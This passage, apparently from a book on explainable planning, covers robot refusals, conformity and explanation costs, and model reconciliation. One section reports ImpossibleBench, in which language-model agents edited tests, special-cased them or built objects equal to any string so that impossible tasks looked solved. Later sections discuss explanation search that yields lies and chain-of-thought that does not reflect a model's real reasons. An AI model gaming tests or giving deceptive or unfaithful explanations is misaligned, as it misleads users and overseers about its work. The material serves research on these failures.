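The program changes the starting situation and can add missing objects, but it does not change what the robot can do. A robot that cannot open doors would therefore ask for an open door without ever saying that it cannot open one. To explain that, it would have to correct the person's beliefs about its abilities.

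An excuse can also expose a mistake in the agent's model. Göbelbecker and colleagues developed the idea partly because the camera on a household robot sometimes failed to detect an object on a table. When the robot says it could finish the task if there were a cup on the table, a person who can see the cup knows the camera missed it.

Sometimes the only useful change is to the goal. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* does not treat dropping a goal as an excuse, but a person can still decide to drop one. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), the answer to "How can I make the task solvable?" is a list of sets of goals, and the user has to give up every goal in one of the sets. If the robot has enough battery to photograph either of two rooms but not both, the commander can choose which room to skip. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of goals, so on a large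 mission the agent would need to show her only a selection.

An excuse helps someone who wants to fix the problem, though Sreedharan and colleagues object that excuses don't give an intuitive account of why a task is unsolvable. A landmark is useful to someone who doubts that there is a problem. The robot can often give both in one sentence: "Every route goes through this door, and I could get in if someone unlocked it."

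### Grounds for refusing an instruction

An agent that has received an order needs to consider more than whether it can find a plan. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, set out five conditions for accepting one:

- The robot knows how to do what the person asks.
- It is physically able to do it, both in general and at present.
- It can do it now, given its other goals.
- Its social role obliges it to do this for this person.
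- The act violates no norm.

The first two conditions concern ability, and the last two concern authority and permission. The remaining one often calls for "later" rather than "no".

They demonstrated the idea with a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no surface ahead, and it replied that it could not because there was no support. The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that it was unsafe. After the person promised to catch it, the robot said "Okay" and walked forward at the next order.

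The person's promise to catch the robot made a difference because the safety rule allowed exceptions. The robot explained why it was refusing, so the person could address that concern, which a refusal without a reason would not have allowed. But the robot accepted the promise without checking whether the person was close enough to catch it. The designers wrote the explanations for each type of refusal by hand, and the demonstration was not a test with ordinary users.

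The order of the checks also matters. The robot checks whether it knows how to perform an act before it checks whether the act is permissible, so if someone orders it to do something harmful that it has never learned, it will say that it does not know how. The person might reasonably offer to teach it. Checking permission first would avoid implying that the robot would comply if it knew how. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and how robots should say 'no'*, likewise argue that the wording of a refusal matters when a command could cause harm.

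A person may want to know what a robot will refuse to do before she gives it an order. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and has to keep its distance from the storage drums. An inspector asks, "why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The software runs the instruction through the rover's decision-making as a test, finds the rule that blocks it, and answers that the waypoint is too close to a drum. The inspector learns that the rover will refuse, and for the right reason. Luckcuck and colleagues have proposed this design but not built it. Anyone who builds it will have to make sure that the test cannot move the rover, and a simulator is the obvious place to start.

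### Language models that only appear to succeed

A software agent that cannot complete a task can often produce something that looks like success, which is usually harder for a robot that cannot get through a door. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often language-model agents produce false signs of success on programming tasks that they cannot complete as asked.

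The researchers used two existing sets of tasks in which automatic tests check whether code works. SWE-bench consists of repairs to real software projects, and LiveCodeBench consists of self-contained programming problems. The researchers changed the tests to contradict the written description of each task. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong answer, such as 3 when the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers for the same input. The researchers instructed agents to put the description first, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flaw. An agent could pass every test only by violating the description or tampering with the tests, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheated.

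GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off programming problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or that counted calls to a function so it could return a different answer the second time. When one task required a value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects were treated as equal to any string.

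The user in these tasks expects every test to pass, and wrongly believes that code following the description can pass them all. If the agent cheats to make the tests pass, she will also wrongly believe that the software does what the description asks. If the agent instead explains that the tests conflict with the description, it corrects her original mistake.

Such cheating can be hard to spot. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 read records of successful cheating, the models caught 86–89% of the cases on the programming problems but only 42–65% on the software repairs. In one repair, Claude Opus 4.1 kept the outdated behaviour it was supposed to replace, and Claude Opus 4 accepted its justification of "backward compatibility".

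Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on the conflicting programming problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the conflicting repairs. Part of the larger drop may have occurred because the request itself changed. The loosest wording told agents to pass all the tests as well as follow the description.

Letting agents hand the task back made a much larger difference on the repairs. In the standard set-up, an agent that failed the tests received the results and had to continue, even though its instructions told it to stop if the tests were flawed. When agents could end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Performance on the original, solvable tasks dropped only slightly. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much weaker, so designers cannot assume that every model will use the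 option.

The cheating rate doesn't directly measure deception. It counts an agent that edits a test against instructions and openly tells the user, but not one that leaves the tests failing and never mentions that they contradict the description. The second agent leaves the user with less information. A fuller test would also score whether the agent told the user in its final message that the task was impossible and why. The study's rates describe models from 2025 or earlier, but researchers can run the same tasks on newer ones.

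## What it costs to conform

An agent that can carry out the expected plan, or something close to it, still has to decide whether doing so is worth the extra effort. The conformity cost measures this effort as the cost of the chosen plan minus the cost of the lowest-cost plan, both calculated in the agent's own model. The rescue robot's best route costs 10 and digging through the rubble costs 16, so digging has a conformity cost of 6.

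A plan that matches human expectations can have a much higher cost than the robot's best plan. In the mock rescue missions that Chakraborti and colleagues used to test balanced plans, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5, while the fully explicable ones averaged 16. These averages come from different sets of problems, so their difference is only a rough guide to the added cost on any one map.

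### Weighing cost against distance

The usual objective for an explicable plan is to minimise the plan's cost plus $\alpha D$, where $D$ is its distance from the expected plan $\pi_h$ and $\alpha$ is a weight. Using the conformity cost instead of the full cost gives the same choice, because it subtracts the same number from every plan's total.

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much extra cost the robot will accept for a given reduction in the distance $D$. Suppose $D$ runs from 0 to 1, and is 0.8 for the robot's best route and 0.3 for digging. Digging takes 6 minutes longer and reduces $D$ by 0.5, so the robot digs only if $\alpha$ is above 12. If the designer had measured costs in seconds, $\alpha$ would have to be 60 times larger to give the same result.

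### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure of distance is the difference in cost, $C(\pi, M^R_h) - C^*_{M^R_h}$. This is the same subtraction as in the conformity cost, but computed in the mental model. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that it assumes the agent knows what costs the person has in mind and that the person judges plans by cost alone.

Another measure looks at how many actions the two plans share. If $A(\pi)$ is the set of actions in a plan, the action distance is

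$$D_A(\pi, \pi_h) = 1 - \frac{|A(\pi) \cap A(\pi_h)|}{|A(\pi) \cup A(\pi_h)|}.$$

Action distance ignores the order of actions, which can matter a great deal. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes in three small moves to the left. The plan is explicable if the car switches on its indicator before the first move, but not if it does so after the last. Both plans contain the same actions, so the action distance between them is zero.

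Two other measures can detect such differences. The causal-link distance compares which actions make later ones possible. The state-sequence distance compares the situation after each step and counts any extra steps in the longer plan as completely different. It detects the late indicator because the light is off during the moves, when other drivers expect it to be on.

Kulkarni and colleagues used people's ratings to decide how to combine the three distances. Twenty licensed drivers each watched simulations of about eight of the 40 plans and marked every action as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions marked explicable. The researchers trained several programs to predict this score from the three distances. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 54% for ridge regression,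 which adds up the distances with fixed weights. For a delivery robot, with 40 training samples, the figures were 75% and 31%.

People's judgements therefore don't seem to follow a simple sum of the distances. But a random forest can fit its training data very closely, so its accuracy is weaker evidence than a test on new problems. The researchers ran such a test with 13 driving problems and ten new participants, who scored the plans chosen with the learned measure higher than the lowest-cost plans on every problem.

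### Searching for an explicable plan

The agent needs a way to find good plans as well as score them. Kulkarni and colleagues call theirs "reconciliation search", though it has nothing to do with model reconciliation and changes nobody's beliefs. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty plan in the agent's actual situation.
2. From the list of unfinished plans, take the one that looks most explicable so far. To judge this, compare it with the steps that would lead to the same situation in the mental model.
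3. If the plan reaches the goal, save it.
4. If it doesn't, extend it with each action the agent could take next. Discard any extension that costs more than a set bound. If the search has already reached the resulting situation another way, keep the extension only if it looks more explicable.
5. Go back to step 2 and continue until the list is empty.

The agent can also stop early and use the best plan it has saved.

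The search continues after it finds a plan because a partial plan's score can rise or fall as the plan grows. For example, the car that switches on its left indicator only after parking scores 2/2 after two actions, but the third action lowers its score to 2/3.

A plan's score can also improve after an odd beginning. Suppose another plan has one puzzling action followed by three sensible ones. Its score starts at 0 and rises to 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. A search that always extends the most explicable partial plan will finish the parking plan first, because the other plan scores 0 after its first step. If the search stopped there, it would return the parking plan, which scores 2/3, and miss the plan that scores 3/4.

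This search chooses which partial plan to extend next by explicability alone, so only the cost bound keeps it away from high-cost plans. If the lowest-cost plan has a cost of 10 and the bound is 12, conforming can add at most 2 to the cost. With a bound of 10, the agent can choose only among its lowest-cost plans. A higher bound allows plans that are more explicable, but it also gives the agent many more plans to examine.

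With a high bound, the explicable plan cost more than the lowest-cost plan in 7 of the 13 driving problems and the same in the other 6. Conforming can add no cost when several plans tie for the lowest cost and only some of them look sensible, but an agent that ignores explicability would pick a sensible one only by luck.

### An upgraded rover and a skilled barman

Chakraborti and colleagues describe a Mars rover whose observer has an outdated model of it. The observer doesn't know that an upgrade lets the rover carry soil and rock samples at the same time. The observer also mistakenly believes that the rover must collect soil whenever it collects rock, and must send data on both to the lander before it can photograph anything from that spot.

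The rover has reached a waypoint and needs one image. It can simply take it. The observer expects six actions:

1. Sample the soil.
2. Transmit the soil data.
3. Empty the sample store.
4. Sample the rock.
5. Transmit the rock data.
6. Take the image.

Conforming adds five actions, so the conformity cost is 5 if each action costs 1. The rover would have to repeat these unnecessary actions at every new waypoint where it takes an image, for a total of 50 over ten waypoints. It could instead correct the observer's model, which would take six corrections to justify taking the image straight away.

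Their other example is a two-handed robot barman that can fill a glass or shake a cocktail with one hand, though its customers think each task takes two. In the plan they expect, the robot fills a glass, pours it into the shaker, refills the glass and pours again, then puts the glass down and picks up the shaker. It could instead hold both the glass and the shaker from the start. Putting the glass down to conform wastes a little time on each drink, much less than the rover wastes by spending most of its time on sampling that nobody needs.

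### Costs that the sum leaves out

An estimate of what it costs to conform is accurate only if the underlying action costs are. Kulkarni and colleagues' delivery robot can save a trip by carrying a drink and an electronic device on the same tray. People expect separate trips because the drink might spill on the device, so the mental model assigns a higher cost to carrying them together. In all eight test problems, the explicable plan cost more than the cheapest one in the robot's model. But if a spill is as likely as people think, part of that difference exists because the robot's model leaves out the cost of a ruined device. The explicable plan may then be better for the robot too.

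The sum can also understate the drawbacks of conforming. A self-driving car with fast sensors may be able to change lanes sharply and safely, but a passenger who assumes it drives as she does may find this reckless. The explicable car therefore changes lanes gradually. Its action costs may include the time it loses, but not the time lost by drivers behind it unless the designer adds that. In a rescue, the same omission could be far more serious, because a trapped survivor has to wait while the robot digs.

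Some actions also have effects the agent cannot undo. Emptying the rover's store counts as one action, just as taking a photograph does. But if the store holds a sample from a distant crater, emptying it to match the observer's expectation could destroy a week's work. A designer can give that action a higher cost when the store is full, or forbid the rover from discarding samples it still needs.

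Conforming also hurts the person, because it leaves her mistaken beliefs in place and may strengthen them. Suppose a mission controller holds the Martian's beliefs. Each time the rover samples soil and rock before taking an image, she gets another reason to think it has to. When she plans the next day's work, she will allow six actions for every image and ask for fewer images than the rover could take. The rover's action costs don't include the images she never requests.

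A serious objection to conforming, which Kulkarni and colleagues mention, is that an agent could, in the extreme case, deceive people by reinforcing their wrong expectations. This can happen even if the agent has no motive to mislead anyone. The objective above contains no term for the accuracy of the person's beliefs, so an agent that follows it will preserve a false belief whenever that makes its plan look more familiar.

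There are also reasons to leave a person's false belief uncorrected for a while. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that explanations add to a person's mental load, which matters most when she is busy with something critical, and that a robot may have no working channel for explaining itself. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot with a software update should introduce its new manoeuvres a few at a time and otherwise keep to its old behaviour, so that it doesn't alarm the user. This is a good defence of conforming temporarily, but only if the robot later reveals the rest. It is much weaker if the person will soon make a decision based on her false belief.

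### Limits instead of weights

Danger is hard to handle with a weight. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) describes a robot arm that hands a person a box. She expects it at location A, close to her, where the robot might knock over a nearby cup. This hardly matters if the cup is empty, but if it contains water, a spill could cause an electric shock. She can't see that the cup is full. Location B is farther from her but safe.

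Suppose the robot's model gives A a score of 60 and B a score of 100, while the mental model gives A 100 and B 50. If the robot adds the two scores with a weight $w$ on the second, it chooses A whenever

$$60 + 100w > 100 + 50w,$$

that is, whenever $w$ is above 0.8. If the mental model happened to use numbers ten times larger, a weight of 0.08 would be enough. A designer who picks a weight that works well for ordinary tasks has no guarantee that it will keep the box away from the cup.

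A hard limit removes the dangerous option before the comparison begins. The method works with policies, which specify an action for every situation, instead of fixed plans, because actions may have uncertain results. Let $V^{\pi}_{M}(s)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average from situation $s$ in model $M$, with later rewards counting for less. The agent maximises $V^{\pi}_{M^R_h}(s)$, its score in the mental model, subject to

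$$V^{\pi}_{M^R}(s) \geq \delta \, V^{*}_{M^R}(s) \quad \text{for every } s,$$

where $V^{*}_{M^R}(s)$ is the best score possible in the agent's model and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. With $\delta = 0.9$, the policy must keep at least 90% of the best score from every situation, including any that the agent reaches midway. Location A keeps only 60%, so the robot rejects it however strongly the person expects it.

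The formula only makes sense when the best score is positive. If the best score is −10, 90% of it is −9, which no policy can reach. For tasks described purely by costs, the designer would need a different limit, such as a maximum conformity cost. Reconciliation search already uses a bound of this kind.

Hanni and colleagues tested the method on a grid where an agent walks beside a cliff. The agent can follow the edge without slipping, but the human thinks it might fall and expects it to stay far away. With $\delta = 0.95$, the agent kept some distance from the edge, but less than the human expected. They also had a real robot bring a napkin to a dining table, where a vase of water stood in the way of its arm. The robot's best plan was to leave the napkin by the vase, where the user couldn't easily reach it. With $\delta = 0.85$, it drove around to her side and put the napkin next to her plate.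 With $\delta = 0.80$, it could move the vase first.

These tests show that the limit changes behaviour in sensible ways, but they measured explicability by the score in the mental model, not by people's reactions. The exact method is also slow. On a 4-by-5 grid with $\delta = 0.9$, it took about 90 minutes to find every policy that no other allowed policy beats outright. A faster method that finds only one such policy took about a second.

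A bigger weakness is the assumption that unsafe behaviour always shows up as a low score. On the small cliff grid, the best route scores about 94 and the longest detour about 90, so Hanni and colleagues suggest a limit of 90/94, or 0.957. Falling off costs 100. Now imagine a route along the edge with a 2% chance of falling. Its average score is roughly

$$0.98 \times 94 - 0.02 \times 100 \approx 90.1,$$

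which is just within the limit. The rule would therefore allow a one-in-fifty chance of going over the cliff as readily as a harmless detour.

The later *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) sets separate limits on danger and on lost task performance. The agent learns explicable behaviour by trial and error while staying within both limits. A harmless detour counts only against the performance limit, while a risk of falling also counts against the safety limit. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks and on a robot arm setting a table. The safety limit applies only on average, so a single run can exceed it, and the search can fail if the limits are too tight.

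Limits also have a drawback, because an agent that follows only a limit ignores any loss of performance within it. If $\delta$ is 0.9 and the best score is 100, it will give up 10 points of real performance to gain one point in the mental model. A weight would prevent that trade. A designer can use both by first ruling out every plan that breaks a safety limit, then weighing conformity cost against distance among the rest.

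## What it costs to explain

An agent that follows its own best plan avoids the conformity cost, but it may then have to explain itself. The explanation cost has four parts. The agent has to compute the explanation and send it. The person has to work out what it means for the plan, and she may misunderstand it and act on a new mistake.

On the rescue map, the robot has to correct the commander's beliefs about two passages. Suppose it needs 20 seconds to work out the explanation and 2 seconds to send it, and she needs 30 seconds to find both passages on her map. There is also a 5% chance that she marks the wrong passage as closed and delays a search team by 10 minutes, which adds an expected 30 seconds. The expected total is 82 seconds, almost three-quarters of which is the commander's and her team's time.

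### Counting corrections

Planning researchers usually replace this sum with the number of corrections, which is 2 here. Chakraborti and colleagues use this number to represent both the person's effort and the difficulty of sending the explanation. A longer explanation is generally harder to understand, and a robot in a collapsed building or on Mars may have little bandwidth to send it. The number is also easy to calculate because it requires no data about the person.

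The count treats all corrections as equally hard to understand. A person can grasp "the passage is closed" in a moment but may need a demonstration to understand "tucking the arm also lowers the torso." Sreedharan and colleagues note that a designer can give each correction its own weight without changing the method, but the designer then has to find out what those weights should be.

The count also leaves out the work of comparing routes once the commander has corrected her map. Two corrections to a large map can leave her with more to work out than five to a small one. After testing their planner with people, Chakraborti and colleagues concluded that the cost should include the difficulty of analysing both the plan and the explanation. Measuring that difficulty would require a model of how well people reason about plans, and Sreedharan and colleagues say researchers are far from having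 one.

The count also leaves out computing time, which often goes up as the count goes down. The explanation that is shortest for the person to read can take the agent longest to find.

### Four kinds of explanation

The simplest explanation lists every difference between the agent's model and the mental model. Sreedharan and colleagues call this a model patch explanation. It always works, because it turns the mental model into a copy of the agent's model, where the plan is already the best one. But it may include many differences that are irrelevant to the plan.

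A plan patch explanation lists only the differences that concern actions in the plan. It is just as easy to compute and usually shorter, but it can leave the person unconvinced. Suppose someone watching the Fetch robot carry a block believes it could throw the block across the room instead. Throwing isn't part of the plan, so the explanation wouldn't mention that the robot can't throw, and she would still think throwing was quicker.

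For the Fetch robot, the minimally complete explanation, the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan look best, is the single fact that driving requires a tucked arm. But a fact the person learns later can undo this explanation. Suppose she finds out that driving also requires a lowered torso. She still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so she now thinks the robot has to tuck its arm and then crouch, and the plan she had accepted looks impossible to her.

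A minimally monotonic explanation prevents this. It is the smallest set of corrections that ensures the plan stays the best one, no matter how many of the remaining differences the person later discovers. The Fetch can give such an explanation with two corrections.

| Explanation | What the Fetch tells the person | Can a later true fact undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Driving requires a tucked arm; driving requires a lowered torso; tucking lowers the torso | No |
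| Plan patch | The same three facts, since all of them concern actions in the plan | Not here |
| Minimally complete | Driving requires a tucked arm | Yes |
| Minimally monotonic | Driving requires a lowered torso; tucking lowers the torso | No |

The minimally monotonic explanation in the table doesn't contain the minimally complete one, but the Fetch can still build on the shorter explanation. If it has already said that driving requires a tucked arm, it only has to add that tucking lowers the torso. The plan then stays the best one even if the person learns that driving requires a lowered torso, because tucking meets both conditions.

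The two facts in the table don't include the need to tuck the arm, so a person who hears only those facts thinks crouching would prepare the robot for driving just as well as tucking its arm. Tucking still counts as "best" because she can think of nothing better, even though she believes crouching is equally good. If she later controls the robot herself, she may make it crouch, leave the arm out and tip it over.

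A plan can also have several minimally complete explanations of the same length. Ranking by length treats them as equal, although one may be much more useful to the person than another.

### Searching for the smallest explanation

To find a minimally complete explanation, the agent searches through possible versions of the mental model:

1. Start with the mental model as it is, with no corrections.
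2. Take the untested version with the fewest corrections and find the lowest cost of any plan in it.
3. If the agent's plan has that cost, stop. The corrections made so far are the explanation.
4. Otherwise, make a new version for each remaining difference by correcting that difference alone.
5. Return to step 2.

The search tests smaller sets of corrections before larger ones, so the first set that works is also the smallest. Each test requires solving a planning problem, and the number of tests can grow quickly. Ten differences give 1,024 possible sets. If the smallest explanation has six corrections, a search without shortcuts has to rule out all 638 smaller sets first.

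One shortcut uses the rival plan that looks best in the version under test. The program first tries correcting the differences that affect that plan or the agent's, because other corrections can't change which of the two looks better. Sreedharan and colleagues show that this shortcut never rules out a valid explanation.

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the other direction, starting from the agent's model and adding the person's mistakes back. It looks for the largest set of mistakes that can stay without ever making the plan look wrong. The explanation corrects the remaining mistakes. If a set of mistakes makes the plan look wrong, the program can skip every larger set that contains it.

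An agent short on time can replace the full test in step 3 with three quicker ones. It checks that its plan works in the corrected model, that either the plan is better there than it was before the corrections or the plan the person expected no longer works, and that every action in its plan contributes something that a later action or the goal needs. A set of corrections can pass all three tests and still leave the person with a better plan in mind than the agent's.

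### Computing time

Chakraborti and colleagues measured computing time on the rover and barman problems with 2, 7 and 10 differences between the models. They used a simplified version of their planner that chooses a plan and its explanation together, so the times include some planning.

| Problem | 2 differences | 7 differences | 10 differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover 1 | 0 corrections, 1.22 s | 1 correction, 5.83 s | 3 corrections, 143.84 s |
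| Rover 2 | 1 correction, 1.79 s | 5 corrections, 125.64 s | 6 corrections, 1,061.82 s |
| Rover 3 | 0 corrections, 8.35 s | 2 corrections, 10.46 s | 3 corrections, 53.22 s |
| Barman 1 | 2 corrections, 18.70 s | 6 corrections, 163.94 s | 6 corrections, 5,576.06 s |
| Barman 2 | 2 corrections, 2.43 s | 4 corrections, 57.83 s | 6 corrections, 953.47 s |
| Barman 3 | 2 corrections, 45.32 s | 5 corrections, 4,183.55 s | 6 corrections, 5,061.50 s |

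In the second rover problem, increasing the number of differences from two to ten raised the computing time from under 2 seconds to almost 18 minutes. The resulting explanation had six corrections. A complete list would have had ten and taken almost no time to compute, so the search took more than four minutes for each of the four corrections it saved the person. In the first barman problem, it took about 23 minutes for each correction saved.

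Whether that is worthwhile depends on when the agent does the computing. This planner does it before the agent acts, so a person who asks for an explanation doesn't have to wait. A rover that plans overnight has 18 minutes to spare, but a rescue robot doesn't and would do better to send all ten corrections or the best shorter set it has found in the time available.

Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, proved that the difficulty lies in the problem and not just in this way of searching. They assumed that every action costs the same and asked whether an explanation with exactly $k$ corrections exists. To answer yes, the agent has to find a set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$ of that size after which its plan $\pi$ works and

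$$C(\pi, M^R_h + \mathcal{E}) \leq C(\pi', M^R_h + \mathcal{E}) \quad \text{for every plan } \pi'.$$

Even checking an explanation is hard, because the agent has to rule out every better plan, whereas a solution to a puzzle such as sudoku is hard to find but easy to check. The paper shows that finding a smallest explanation is among the hardest problems in a class called $\Sigma_2^p$, which covers problems of the form "there is a choice such that every reply fails". Computer scientists know of no method that is fast on all such problems and think it unlikely that one exists. Listing every difference between the models takes time that grows only in proportion to their size.

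Typical cases may take less time than the worst case. *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) compares the search described above with three alternatives on 100 problems from four standard planning domains. The most successful alternative turns the task into a game between a leader and a follower. The leader chooses the corrections and carries out the agent's plan, and the follower then tries to find a shorter plan. If the follower can't, the leader's corrections are a valid explanation.

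Both the ordinary search and the game solved all 100 problems within the 30-minute limit. On block-stacking problems, where the smallest explanations had about three corrections, the game took between 1.5 and 7 seconds on average and the search took 9 to 16. On the largest air-travel problems, where about two corrections were enough, the search took under a minute and the game took more than five. Sreedharan and Bercher think the search did well because it finds short explanations early. Their models also differed by only five facts, so there were at most 32 sets of corrections to test. These results therefore don't show that either method could handle ten differences, which took Chakraborti and colleagues' planner up to an hour and a half.

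### Answering only the question asked

A minimally complete explanation has to show that the agent's plan is at least as good as every alternative the person could think of, but often the person has only one in mind. Suppose the commander's map shows three shortcuts from the same hall, each of which would be better than the robot's route if it hadn't collapsed. The collapses are at different points, so the robot has to mention all three. If the commander asks only "why not take the north shortcut?", the robot can just mention the collapse on that shortcut.

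In symbols, the agent needs the smallest set of corrections after which

$$C(\pi, \widehat{M}^R_h) \leq C(\pi', \widehat{M}^R_h)$$

for each alternative $\pi'$ that she names, instead of for every possible plan. The saving can be temporary, since she may ask about the other two shortcuts next. The condition also has a loophole. A plan that doesn't work has infinite cost by convention, so if the commander thinks both routes are impossible, the formula counts them as equal and the agent has nothing more to explain. A designer should therefore also require that the agent's plan works in the corrected model.

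If a user asks why a robot didn't take the north shortcut, the robot may not need to correct her model. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats such a question as a temporary constraint on the agent's own model. The robot can plan again with the shortcut required and show her the new route. If it takes 20 minutes longer, she can compare the two plans directly. A single example is quick to understand, but if her question allowed many routes, it doesn't prove that all of them are worse.

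In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) measured how much shorter such answers can be. A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent chooses its actions using explicit beliefs, goals and ready-made plans. In one example, an agent that wants coffee can use the kitchen if it has a staff card, take a pod from Ann's office if she is there, or buy coffee at a shop. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen.

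If someone asks "why did you get your own card?", the full answer has six parts:

- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- Its own card was available.
- A staff card, its own or a colleague's, was available, so it could use the kitchen.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It prefers using its own card to borrowing one.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If she asks "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the agent's explanation needs only two parts: its own card was available, and it prefers using that to borrowing one. The method leaves out any goal that both options serve and the reasons for choices the agent made before the options diverged. It also assumes that she accepts whatever the agent did before the action she asked about.

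Winikoff then generated 1,000 random sets of goals and plans. The typical contrastive answer stopped getting longer once the full explanation had more than ten parts, so it shortened the longest explanations the most.

Winikoff also tested the explanations on people, using a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Among the 104 participants whose responses he analysed, those who read contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who read full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. In two of six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. If so, extra sentences can reduce trust as well as take time to read. But the systems in the study were trustworthy, so the trust scores don't show whether contrastive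 explanations would also increase trust in less trustworthy systems.

A contrastive answer can leave out what the person wants to know if the agent guesses the wrong alternative. In one scenario, the explanation contrasted using a spatula to flip a pancake with throwing it in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred the full explanation. Winikoff thinks they may never have considered throwing it. When the person doesn't name an alternative, his method can cover all the plausible ones, but this makes the answer longer again.

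### Saying the most informative thing first

Sometimes the person has no alternative in mind and just wants to know what the robot is doing. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, looked for the few actions that would tell her the most. Let $P(\pi)$ be the probability that she gives to the robot's actual plan, and $P(\pi \mid o)$ the probability after she hears a message $o$. For a robot with a known starting situation, the information gained is

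$$\log P(\pi \mid o) - \log P(\pi).$$

Suppose a person thinks a robot is equally likely to be following any of four plans of equal length. If all four begin in the central corridor, "I will go to the central corridor" gives her no information, and the probability she assigns to the robot's actual plan stays at one quarter. If only the robot's plan includes picking up a red circle, "I will grab a red circle" raises that probability to one, a gain of two bits. The most informative actions to announce are those in the robot's plan but not in the other likely plans.

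Persiani and Hellström asked ten people to guess the goal of a robot in a simulated warehouse, where it had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. Participants read a growing list of the robot's planned actions. When the list started with the most informative actions, 85% of guesses were right after a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. To do as well, participants needed half the plan when the actions were listed backwards and almost all of it when they were listed in order.

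The method shortens the explanation of what the robot is doing but doesn't explain why. The commander could learn from one sentence that the robot is heading through P2 to P3 and still believe it is driving into a fire.

### Concepts the person lacks

The methods so far assume that the agent and the person describe the world in the same terms. People often adjust for differences in vocabulary. Sreedharan et al. give the example of a doctor who explains a diagnosis more technically to colleagues than to a patient. This may be harder for an agent that has learned from data, because its internal representations may not correspond to any words people use.

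Suppose a robot has learned to avoid floors that make its wheels vibrate in a certain pattern. Telling the commander "this floor has vibration pattern 14" counts as one correction but means nothing to her. The robot could teach her the pattern, which might take an hour. It could also say "the floor is slippery", which she would understand in a second, but this may be wrong because some floors with that pattern could be loose instead.

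An agent can learn to translate its reasons into terms that both sides understand, but the translation is usually approximate. Sreedharan and colleagues discuss LIME, a machine learning method that explains one decision at a time. It uses features that people can understand to build a simple model that behaves like the complicated one in similar cases. The person then learns about the simple model, which may not match the original elsewhere. If the explanation is kept short by leaving out where the approximation stops working, the commander may conclude that the robot avoids all slippery floors. She may then send it on a mission that it will refuse, or expect it to avoid a wet corridor that it will drive into.

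### False explanations

Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their complexity paper that model reconciliation can generate lies once corrections no longer have to agree with the agent's model. The agent still tries to make its plan look best to the person, but it can now tell her things it believes are false. The book on explainable planning adapts the same methods to lying and deception in adversarial settings, such as when an observer is an opponent.

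An agent that is allowed to lie never needs a longer explanation than one that must be truthful, because it can still choose to tell the truth, and its explanation can be much shorter. In the example with three collapsed shortcuts, the robot could falsely report that the hall where the shortcuts start is blocked. That one statement would replace three true ones and make the robot's route look just as sensible. But the commander might then tell her search teams to skip the hall, where survivors could be waiting.

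An agent that minimises the number of corrections has a reason to lie whenever lying takes fewer corrections than telling the truth, even if nobody designed it to deceive. A higher penalty for lies doesn't remove the problem. If the penalty is 1 for a true correction and 5 for a false one, the agent will still lie when one false statement can replace six true ones. A rule that excludes all false statements is safer, for the same reason that a hard limit on danger is safer than a weight. Persiani and Hellström's measure includes such a rule, because it gives a score of minus infinity to any message that mentions an action outside the robot's plan.

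### Stated reasons and real reasons

When a planning agent explains its plan using the same model it planned with, it cites facts that made that plan the best one. A language model's written explanation, by contrast, may be unfaithful, meaning that the reasons it gives are not the ones that produced its answer.

An explanation can be unfaithful even if every statement in it is true. Suppose an assistant recommends a hotel and says that it is quiet. The hotel is quiet, but the assistant chose it because its instructions mentioned the hotel by name. The user now believes that the assistant looks for quiet hotels, so she will rely on the assistant the next time she needs one. The explanation was quick to read, but it left her with a worse mental model of the assistant than she had before.

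Researchers have mostly studied faithfulness in chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested it by changing this text, for instance by inserting mistakes, and checking whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably wasn't relying on the reasoning it had written. How much models relied on their reasoning varied greatly between tasks, and larger, more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most tasks.

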